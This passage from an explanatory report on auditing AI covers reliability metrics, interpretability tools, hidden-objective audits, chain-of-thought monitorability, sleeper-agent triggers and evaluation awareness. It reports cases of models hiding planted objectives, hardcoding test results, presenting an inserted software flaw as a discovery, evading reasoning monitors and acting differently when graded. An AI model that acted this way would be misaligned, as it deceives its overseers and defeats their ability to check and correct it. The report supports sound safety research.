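|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, actions and cost | Five runs per task |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives small changes | Five paraphrases per task, injected faults, and altered data formats and tool interfaces |
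| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence indicates its success | The agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Another language model reviewed the agent's actions |

By "predictability" they mean only failure signalling, not whether an outsider can foresee what the agent will do.

For outcome consistency, the researchers take the share of successful runs p for each task and average over all T tasks:

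C = (1/T) · Σ (2p − 1)²

A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one on which it succeeds half the time scores 0. If the agent succeeds in four runs out of five, p is 0.8 and the score is 0.6² = 0.36. If it approves a refund in three runs and denies it in two, the score is 0.04.

An earlier version of the paper gave a score of 0 to every task without a unanimous result. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the formula compared two kinds of variance that differ by a factor of K/(K − 1) for K runs, so the ratio exceeded 1 whenever the runs disagreed. The corrected formula divides the observed variance, p(1 − p), by its maximum, 0.25, and subtracts the result from 1, which simplifies to (2p − 1)².

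Consistency measures something that accuracy doesn't. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks has a consistency score of 1, while one that succeeds three times in five on every task scores 0.04. Both are 60% accurate, but a company can have its staff handle the tasks that the first agent is known to fail.

### Two years of small gains

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability, the average of the first three dimensions, rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. In Princeton's table, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Part of the contrast arises because even the weakest agents scored at least 0.84 for robustness, which left little room to improve.

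Agents tended to choose similar types of action in each run but to perform them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. The outcome formula may also explain some of the small models' advantage, because it rewards consistent failure. The least accurate agent in the table has an outcome consistency of 0.80, the fifth highest. Five runs are also too few for a precise score. An agent with an even chance of success on each run would average 0.2 rather than 0.

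Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, and nobody can tell from its confidence which answers to check. Discrimination, the researchers' term for how well confidence separates successes from failures, generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. The most accurate agent in the table had a discrimination AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. A company that sent only low-confidence cases to its staff would have missed many of that agent's errors.

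Recent models broke fewer safety rules on τ-bench, and the most common violation was getting a charge or refund wrong. The researchers left safety out of the overall average because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

### Sensitivity to wording

The researchers had GPT-4o paraphrase each task the way people really type, with abbreviations and small mistakes. For example, a formal question about the French capital became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" They measured robustness as accuracy on the paraphrases divided by accuracy on the original wording. This ratio ranges from 0.76 to 0.96 in the table, so the most sensitive agent lost about a quarter of its accuracy.

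Most leading models handled paraphrases well on τ-bench, but several did much worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline task allows only a few valid actions, whereas an agent that interprets a research question slightly differently may start an entirely different search.

If two loan applicants describe the same circumstances in different words, one could be approved and the other refused. Batch-invariant kernels don't prevent this, because they only help the same wording get the same decision each time. Someone who writes in a second language can't be expected to know which phrasing will get an approval.

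Technical faults seemed to matter much less, and most agents scored close to 1. The researchers injected faults into 20% of calls to tools and other services, but their published pseudocode retries each affected call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Under that procedure, only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent, which makes the high scores less reassuring.

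### How far these results reach

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They also tested only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) per benchmark, and another might give different results. They used a language model to judge safety, and it can make mistakes. Their choice of metrics and how to average them is partly subjective. Testing at temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they are in products that need a higher temperature for good accuracy.

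The researchers accept that a perfect model would need no separate work on reliability, since a model that is always right is always consistent. But they point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that developers keep giving them harder tasks.

Newer models still vary a great deal from run to run on hard tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven models on 100 programming tasks, running each task five times. Claude Opus 5.5 met every requirement in at least one run on 47 tasks, but in all five runs on only nine. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 36 and 15. The researchers chose difficult tasks, so everyday work would probably show less variation.

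The overall scores hardly changed between runs, because good and bad runs on different tasks cancelled out. Claude Fable 5.1 varied more within tasks than any other model, yet its average score was the most stable. A regulator who repeated the whole benchmark and got the same total could easily conclude that the model behaves consistently, but an individual user would find it inconsistent.

A single measure of consistency can also hide inconsistency elsewhere. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) compared coding agents on the number of steps they took, the commands they ran and the code they produced. Agents that were consistent on one of these were often inconsistent on another, so an auditor would have to decide which kind of consistency matters for a given use.

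### Small errors over many steps

If each step of a task has a 99% chance of success, the steps are independent and a single error ruins the task, the chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

Raising the success rate per step to 99.9% increases the chance of completing the whole task to 90%. To reach 99%, the agent could make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

Real agents don't fit this formula well. They can notice a failed test and correct their code, which makes an error less damaging. Their errors also aren't independent, because a misunderstanding at the start can spoil every later step. In the programming benchmark, the typical run took between 33 and 166 steps depending on the model, but within each model, longer runs scored neither clearly better nor clearly worse. Vrdoljak and colleagues found no sign of the steep decline that the formula predicts, although some of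 the extra steps may have been checks that prevented errors.

The formula is a better guide when an agent can't undo its actions. A coding agent can rewrite a faulty function, but an agent that has sent a payment to the wrong account can't fix the mistake by trying again. For such tasks, a success rate that sounds high for one action can be far too low for an agent that takes many actions a day.

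### Replaying a decision

Exact repeatability is useful in an audit. With batch-invariant kernels and the same model, software and type of chip, an auditor can run a disputed request once and check whether the output matches the record exactly. *DiFR* notes that this gets harder when providers use different chips and software. The auditor also needs the complete input, including whatever the agent retrieved from databases or websites at the time, so the check depends on what the developer logged.

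Repeatability also makes experiments easier to interpret. An auditor who suspects that an applicant's phrasing caused a refusal can change only the phrasing and attribute any difference in the result to that change, not to server load.

A fixed answer can hide how close the decision was. If the scores for "approve" and "refuse" are almost tied, a repeatable system still returns the same word every time. To find out how easily the decision could change, an auditor has to look at the underlying probabilities or try many small variations of the request.

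Even a complete replay covers only a case that has already happened. Replaying a rejected newcomer's application on the lender's network would confirm that the record was genuine, but it wouldn't show which other unusual applicants the network would reject.

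## Can anyone see why a model decided as it did?

A replay doesn't explain why the lender's network rejected the newcomer. An auditor can look for the reason inside the network. If the system is a language model, the auditor can also read the reasoning that many such models write before they answer. European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, but a lender can give a true explanation only if somebody can find the real reason.

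### Neurons with many meanings

Each stage of a neural network consists of neurons, and each neuron computes one number from the numbers it receives. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so studying what each one responds to is rarely enough to understand the network.

The usual explanation is superposition. A network keeps track of features, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in French" or "this applicant is self-employed". It has more features than neurons, so it represents each feature as a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Three features can share two neurons, for example, if they use these patterns:

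A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron has the value 1 when A is present and −0.5 when B or C is, so it has no single meaning. To measure a feature, a later stage multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in the feature's pattern and adds the results. When only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and the network can ignore negative results. When A and B are both present, the neurons hold the sum of the two patterns, (0.5, 0.87), and the result is about 0.5 for both A and B, half of what each gives alone.

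The arrangement works as long as few features are present at once. With thousands of neurons, a network has room for a huge number of patterns that barely interfere with each other. An auditor therefore can't expect to find a single neuron that represents "newcomer" in the lender's network, and switching off any one neuron would disturb many features.

### Recovering readable features

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to undo superposition. Researchers run the original model on a lot of text and record h, the list of neuron values at one stage. They then train the autoencoder to turn h into a much longer list f, and to rebuild h from f:

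f = max(0, W·h + b)

ĥ = V·f + c

W, V, b and c are the autoencoder's own parameters. Training looks for the values that minimise

|h − ĥ|² + λ·Σ f_i

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises having many entries of f active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers hope that minimising the two terms together gives each recurring pattern its own entry in f. They label each entry, for example "AI regulation", by looking at the texts on which its value is highest.

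The reconstruction is never perfect, and whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild has no label. The researchers also choose the length of f, and a different length produces different features. The labels are guesses based on examples. Even a correctly labelled feature may have no effect on the decision, just as a medical model can contain information about the hospital without using it.

Circuit tracing deals with this last problem by following one computation from input to output. The researchers replace parts of the model with readable features, run a single prompt, calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and draw the result as a graph. They can then suppress a feature in the original model and check whether the answer changes as expected from the graph.

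### How Claude added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. For one prompt, which asked for the sum of 36 and 59, the resulting graph showed two pathways working in parallel.

One pathway, whose features responded to numbers of roughly the right size, estimated that the sum was near 92. The other pathway used only the last digits, combining "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5". The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the correct answer.

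When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing arithmetic.

Someone who read only the answer and the explanation would have noticed nothing wrong, because the sum was right and the schoolbook method is valid. This is harmless in arithmetic. But if a language model refused a loan because of something in the applicant's name and then cited a short employment history, the explanation might be an acceptable ground for refusal even though it wasn't why the model refused.

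Circuit tracing is far from able to check such explanations routinely. According to Anthropic, it captured only a fraction of the computation even on short, simple prompts, and a person needed several hours to understand the graph it produced for a prompt of a few dozen words. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A loan file can run to thousands of words, so an auditor might use the method to investigate one suspicious pattern but couldn't use it to explain every refusal.

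### An audit with a planted objective

Reading a feature helps an auditor only if it leads to a fault the auditor didn't already know about. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to believe that reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, have certain biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. They also trained it to exploit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

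Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had planted. Three teams had the model's weights (its parameters) and its training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find the objective.

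This is the best-known evidence that auditors need more than a customer's access, but it comes from only four teams. The team that failed lacked both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered more.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Human audits are slow, and a team can't repeat one after it has learned the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, including flattering every user and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, through sample conversations and through documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. These combinations produced 56 models.

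The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
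| Making the model write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal values towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Without the helper model, they were no better than ordinary chat, mostly because the agent seldom used them well. In two-thirds of the audits that offered raw text continuation, the agent never tried it.

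Tools that read or changed internal values raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but had little effect on it or slightly lowered it on the others. The honesty adjustment did worst because it often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

Sparse autoencoders sometimes found the right evidence. In one model with a planted scepticism towards AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8, although two of the tools that don't look inside the model reached 15. Another model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent didn't infer the cheating from these features and kept asking general questions about coding.

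Differences between the two tests may explain why these results seem to contradict the earlier audit, in which the teams with inside access won. AuditBench didn't give its agent the training data, which may have been what let those teams win. Its agent was also a small model, and human specialists might have made better use of the same evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that stronger agents may need less help with their tools.

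Real auditors also have to avoid flagging harmless models, but all 56 models in the benchmark have a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would make this mistake. Even with something to find in every model, the agent did badly on the hardest group, which had learned its behaviour from sample conversations and had the stricter training against confession. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

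### Words that a model doesn't write

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic described a tool that translates a model's internal values into ordinary words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls it the Jacobian lens. For each layer (stage) of the model, the researchers calculated how a small change in the neuron values h would change the values at the final layer, both at that point in the text and later. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts, which gave one table of numbers per layer:

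J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

To read a layer, the researchers multiply its values by J and apply the model's normal last step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the layer's contents generally make the model more likely to use, even if it doesn't use them this time.

In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The model wrote only the sentence. The lens showed "nine" at the middle layers and "seven" at later ones.

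The researchers also applied the lens to the model with the planted objective from the 2025 audit. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?", and neither word ever appeared in a comparison model without the objective. An older, simpler version of the technique showed neither word. However, the researchers already knew the objective and chose the two words based on it. An outsider would have had to pick them out from a list that also contained "chat", "assistant" and "prompt".

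The lens has also provided evidence from a commercial model. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked it to find a flaw in some software. When the model failed to find one, it inserted a flaw and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course, and "fake" before any word about deception appeared in its text.

However, a single word can be ambiguous. "Fake" was also a top word when an earlier model, Opus 4.5, correctly recognised that somebody had given it fabricated search results. The lens produces a list of words without showing how they relate, so an auditor has to work out from the context whether the model is deceiving someone or has noticed a deception. The researchers can't make sense of some lists.

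A more serious limitation is that much of what a model does bypasses these words. Anthropic reports that a model still chats fluently and recalls simple facts when researchers suppress the part of its activity that the lens reads. In one test, Claude used the tense of a passage written in the past tense both to continue it and to answer a question about when the events took place, but "past" appeared in the lens only when it was asked the question.

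A language model that screens loan applications might use an applicant's sex or nationality in the same automatic way, so an auditor who finds nothing suspicious in the word lists can't conclude that the model ignored these attributes. The researchers warn that well-practised misbehaviour could also bypass the lens.

### Interpretability as an audit tool

Unlike a set of test questions, interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, can reveal faults that an auditor hasn't thought of. The readable pneumonia model also made this possible, and the lens does so to a lesser degree when it shows "reward" during a multiplication. Even if a model has learned to hide a behaviour when it answers, traces of that behaviour may remain inside it.

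Auditors can also test whether a feature caused a refusal by suppressing it and running the application again. Anthropic's researchers did something similar after training Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about its principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask. On a test of whether the model would admit to a fabricated result, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody interrupted it during the test. After the training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" were more prominent in the lens. When the researchers removed the patterns for these and related words, the score rose to 0.22, which is good evidence that the patterns were affecting the model's behaviour.

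But the same experiment shows that a developer can use training to change what the lens displays. If regulators relied on a single tool like this, developers would have a reason to train models to look good in it, whether or not the models' behaviour improved.

Most of the successes also involve planted faults. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small, readable part of a model, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise by accident. Because every available tool covers only part of a model's computation, a clean result is weak evidence that the model is safe. A suspicious feature is far more useful, since it gives an auditor something specific to test.

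### What weights and training data add

An auditor who has a model's weights can read its internal values, change them and run the model again, or compare the model with an earlier version. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, an agent that compared internal values before and after a round of training identified the subject of that training much more accurately than one that could only ask questions. They also cite an audit of models that deliberately underperformed on tests, in which access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify those models.

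Even the tools that did best in AuditBench need more access than an ordinary customer has. Users of a normal chat window can't force the first words of an answer or make the model write the user's message. A provider could allow both without handing over the weights, so a regulator who wants better audits but worries about the weights being stolen could start with these two kinds of access.

Outsiders can already do such work on open models, whose developers publish the weights. *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the Jacobian lens, reproduces a small example on one of them. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiments on Claude without the company's cooperation, and auditors' legal rights of access vary widely.

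Training data can show where a behaviour came from, which the weights alone may not reveal. With the data, an auditor could have traced both the asthma error and the lender's misread zeros. For many systems of this kind, looking at the data is probably a quicker way to find a shortcut than studying the neurons.

### Does the written reasoning mention the hint?

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. An auditor can read it in minutes without special tools. Its usefulness depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it describes the computation that produced the answer.

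Researchers often test faithfulness with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint has probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. The faithfulness score is the share of these switches where the reasoning mentions the hint.

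Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, 39%. In one type of hint, which a monitor would particularly want to know about, the model was told that it had obtained the answer through unauthorised access. Claude mentioned these hints 41% of the time and R1 only 19%.

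Other tests give very different figures for the same model. Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews such experiments, cites one with 445 logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An auditor could therefore give R1 a very high or very low score by choosing the hints, so a developer's claim that its model is, say, 80% faithful means little without the details of the test.

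Researchers also alter the reasoning itself, by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or paraphrasing it, and see whether the answer changes. If a model gives the same answer without half of its reasoning, the answer probably didn't depend on that half.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports an experiment with pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered "yes" to both and supported each answer with a plausible argument. A bias towards one answer had apparently determined the response before the model wrote its argument. Reasoning models also did this, though less often than others.

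An auditor who reads one such argument cannot notice the problem, because it appears only when someone asks the reverse question. The lender's auditor could run a similar test by submitting the same file under a different name and comparing the reasons as well as the decisions.

### From explanation to monitoring

Many safety researchers settle for less than a full explanation. They want monitorability, which means that a reader of the model's reasoning can tell whether the model is misbehaving. The reader is usually another AI model, because no human team could keep up with the volume of text.

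A chain of thought can leave out a lot and still meet this standard. The hint tests may even make it look worse than it is, because a model can copy a hinted answer without any intermediate steps. If a task is too hard to do in one go, the model has to write down some of its working, which the monitor can read. METR's researchers argued along these lines in a 2025 post, calling written reasoning potentially "highly informative" despite its unfaithfulness.

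A model's reasoning provides evidence that is missing from its actions. Suppose a model does badly on a test of dangerous skills. It may lack the skills or be underperforming on purpose, and its wrong answers look the same in either case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses this example to explain why the company monitors reasoning as well as actions.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, that the new model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information.

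OpenAI measured this by having a monitor judge what Astra had done in a range of tasks, such as whether it had cheated on a programming problem. The score depends on how many bad runs the monitor catches and how many good runs it clears:

score = (share of bad runs caught) × (share of good runs cleared)

A monitor that catches 80% of bad runs and clears 90% of good ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0.

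Monitors that saw only the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes nothing. Most of the difference disappeared when it wrote more. In two sets of tasks, however, a gap remained even when the researchers compared reasoning of the same length. There, information the researchers had added to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave what looked like an independent justification in its reasoning, much as Claude had done with its sum.

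Monitors that saw only a model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol. But in one task where both models leaked confidential figures, Astra was easier to catch partly because it hid them more clumsily.

Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. The researchers gave models ordinary questions with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to avoid certain words. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then answered correctly.

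That question asked for a historical fact, which the model could recall without reasoning. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside innocent text. But Astra can now do a considerably wider range of tasks without written reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks a model can do this way may have become about ten times longer.

OpenAI stresses that its most worrying results come from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol in its other evaluations. Both are reasons to think Astra rarely tries to hide anything, but they don't make its reasoning a better record of its decisions.

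### How much weight can written reasoning bear?

In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper that described written reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. The evidence from Astra supports both parts of that description. Monitors that could read its reasoning still did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions, so ignoring the reasoning would be a mistake.

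People may take sound-looking reasoning as proof that a decision was sound. They are most likely to be misled when the task is easy for the model. An agent that sabotages a large software project probably has to plan, and the plan may appear in its written reasoning. Deciding whether to shortlist a CV or approve a loan takes a capable model very little work, so it can reach a biased decision first and write acceptable reasons afterwards. Many uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk are simpler tasks like these. For them, comparing decisions on matched applications gives better evidence than reading the model's reasons.

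Written reasoning may not remain useful for long, even for complex tasks. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a critical analysis of the system card, predicts that in a year written reasoning will very probably be unable to serve its present safety function. OpenAI is less definite, but says that similar declines in future models would soon make it much less confident in its current monitoring. It is looking into alternatives, including monitors that read internal values, which would bring back all the difficulties of interpretability.

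Design choices could speed up the decline. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at OpenAI's use of looped Transformers. These networks run the same layers several times before they produce a token, so more of the computation can take place without text. OpenAI is fairly confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The experts worried more that competitors would take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

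A standard of this kind would need to cover access as well as measurement. Apollo Research, an outside organisation, had three days to test Astra for deceptive behaviour and could see the model's reasoning on two of them. It had never had access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. Only OpenAI could measure the decline from one model to the next, and the public knows about it because the company chose to publish the result.

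## Why can a system pass its tests and behave differently in use?

Few auditors can see inside a model or read its reasoning, so most judge it by what it does in tests and assume it will act the same way in use. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much such observations can establish, even with unlimited data.

### Weak and strong predictability

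The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, consider an observer who watches an agent in one environment and records the information it has, its decisions and the outcomes. They assume the agent chooses using a world model, an internal representation of what causes what. The observer can't see this model but can work out which world models would fit the record.

Then the environment changes in some way σ. In a situation c, each world model implies a preference gap between two decisions, d and d*:

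Δ = E[Y | do(σ, d), c] − E[Y | do(σ, d*), c]

Y is the outcome the agent tries to maximise, on a scale from 0 to 1. The notation do(σ, d) means that the environment has changed and the agent takes decision d. If Δ is positive, the agent prefers d.

The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision d*. For this there has to be an alternative d that comes out better under every world model that fits the record, so that

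min Δ > 0

where the minimum runs over all those world models. The agent is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision except one. Weak predictability may be all a regulator needs, provided that the decisions the observer can rule out are the dangerous ones.

### The patient with a second drug

In the researchers' example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Recovery depends on the treatment, on blood pressure (Z, either 0 or 1) and on hidden traits that divide patients into five equally common types. The observer knows how often each combination of treatment, blood pressure and outcome occurs, but not which type a patient belongs to. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1.

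The table shows two world models, A and B, that both fit the record.

| Patient type | Z in training | Recovers in training with | With the second drug, according to A | With the second drug, according to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Treatment 1 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
| 3 | 0 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| 4 | 1 | Either | Either | Either |
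| 5 | 0 | Neither | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| Recovery rate, treatment 0 | | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Recovery rate, treatment 1 | | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A and B agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. They disagree about the other three types, which never had that blood pressure in training. An AI that learned A would choose treatment 1 for patients on the second drug, and one that learned B would choose treatment 0. The two would have behaved identically until then, and more training records of the same kind would not distinguish them.

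The observer can still calculate that, across all the world models that fit, the advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Since it could have either sign, the observer can't rule out either treatment, and the AI is not even weakly predictable. The width of that range, 1.2, is twice the share of patients whose blood pressure was 0 in training (60%). If only 5% had been in that group, the range would have been 0.1 wide, and the observer could probably have told which treatment the AI would choose. Tests are a better guide to how a system will behave in use when they include many cases like the ones it will meet there.

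### What the result assumes

Bellot and colleagues assume that an agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions match what happens in training, that it always takes the decision with the best expected outcome, and that the observer knows what outcome it is maximising. Real systems probably meet none of these conditions exactly, so the researchers recalculated the example with weaker assumptions.

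| Assumption | Lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 | Lowest possible advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully competent agent | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Beliefs slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Agent pursues a proxy that agrees with at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Agent pursues a proxy with no known link to recovery | −1 | −1 |

The observer can rule out one treatment only if the other's lowest possible advantage is above 0. A value of −1 means the record gives no information. If the agent maximises only roughly, the lowest possible advantage must be above some margin λ instead of 0, because the agent might not distinguish between two options that are nearly equally good.

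The limits get tighter, however, if the observer has watched the agent in several environments or knows something about the causes at work. For example, the observer might know that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery once they account for a third variable.

These limits describe a worst case because they include every world model that fits the record, however contrived, whereas training may favour some over others. A language model may also lack a single coherent world model, but that would make it no easier to predict, since the observer would lose the main constraint on what it might do.

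### Distribution shift

The second drug is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use. A shift can change which cases a system receives, as it did when the lender opened its service to newcomers. It can also change the likely outcome of a case, as when a recession makes the same applicant less likely to repay. Distribution shift also affected the X-ray networks in Indiana and the CoinRun player when the researchers moved the coin.

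How well an observer can predict an agent's decisions depends heavily on what the observer knows about the shift. With the second drug, the observer at least knew that blood pressure would be fixed at 1. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the observer and agent know only that something about a variable will change, but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much past behaviour they have seen.

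Data on the new cases helps somewhat, even before anyone knows their outcomes. Suppose the medical AI moves to older patients, 90% of whom have Z = 1, compared with 40% in training. If the observer and the AI both know this, the advantage of treatment 1 can't be lower than −0.55. That still isn't enough to rule out a treatment, but such data is easy to get. The lender could easily have seen the zeros by looking at a few newcomers' files before it opened the service.

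### Behaviour that depends on a trigger

The difference between inputs in testing and in use can be as small as one phrase. Some models behave normally on almost every input but very differently when a particular cue, called a trigger, appears. Ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger, so such a model can pass thousands of them.

Safety training doesn't necessarily remove the hidden behaviour. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, showed this using models deliberately given such behaviour. Researchers have since made progress on detection, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews some of that progress. A scanner from Microsoft searches for triggers without prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 models altered to produce a fixed output when triggered, and raised no false alarms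 on 13 clean models. It was also tested on six models altered to write insecure code, which varies more than a fixed output, and reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of them.

All of these models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would still have about a one-in-four chance of flagging none of the 13.

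Other methods look for the hidden behaviour without finding the exact trigger. In controlled experiments, simple classifiers of a model's internal values detected when it was about to switch to the hidden behaviour, with an AUC above 0.99. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that produces phrases related to the trigger. On a public reconstruction of the 2024 set-up, none of those phrases set off the hidden behaviour, but they would have given an auditor a good idea where to look. Specialised training has also removed some hidden behaviours without anyone knowing the trigger. None of these methods can certify that a model has no trigger.

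Internal checks can miss a trigger if they look for the wrong thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with a harmless trigger that makes it switch from English to French. Classifiers that identify the language from the model's internal values still detected English through the middle and later layers, so a defence that searched those layers for signs of French would have found none.

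Training can also produce trigger-like behaviour that nobody designed. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks it could find, many of them impossible to complete honestly. The model cheated on graded tasks but did no worse than ordinary Claude on other safety tests. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, they could get it to do things it had otherwise refused. An auditor whose tests didn't mention grading would have passed this model.

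### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. It matters for the same reason as blood pressure does in the medical example. If a model nearly always recognises tests and behaves differently when it does, the tests provide little evidence of how it behaves outside them.

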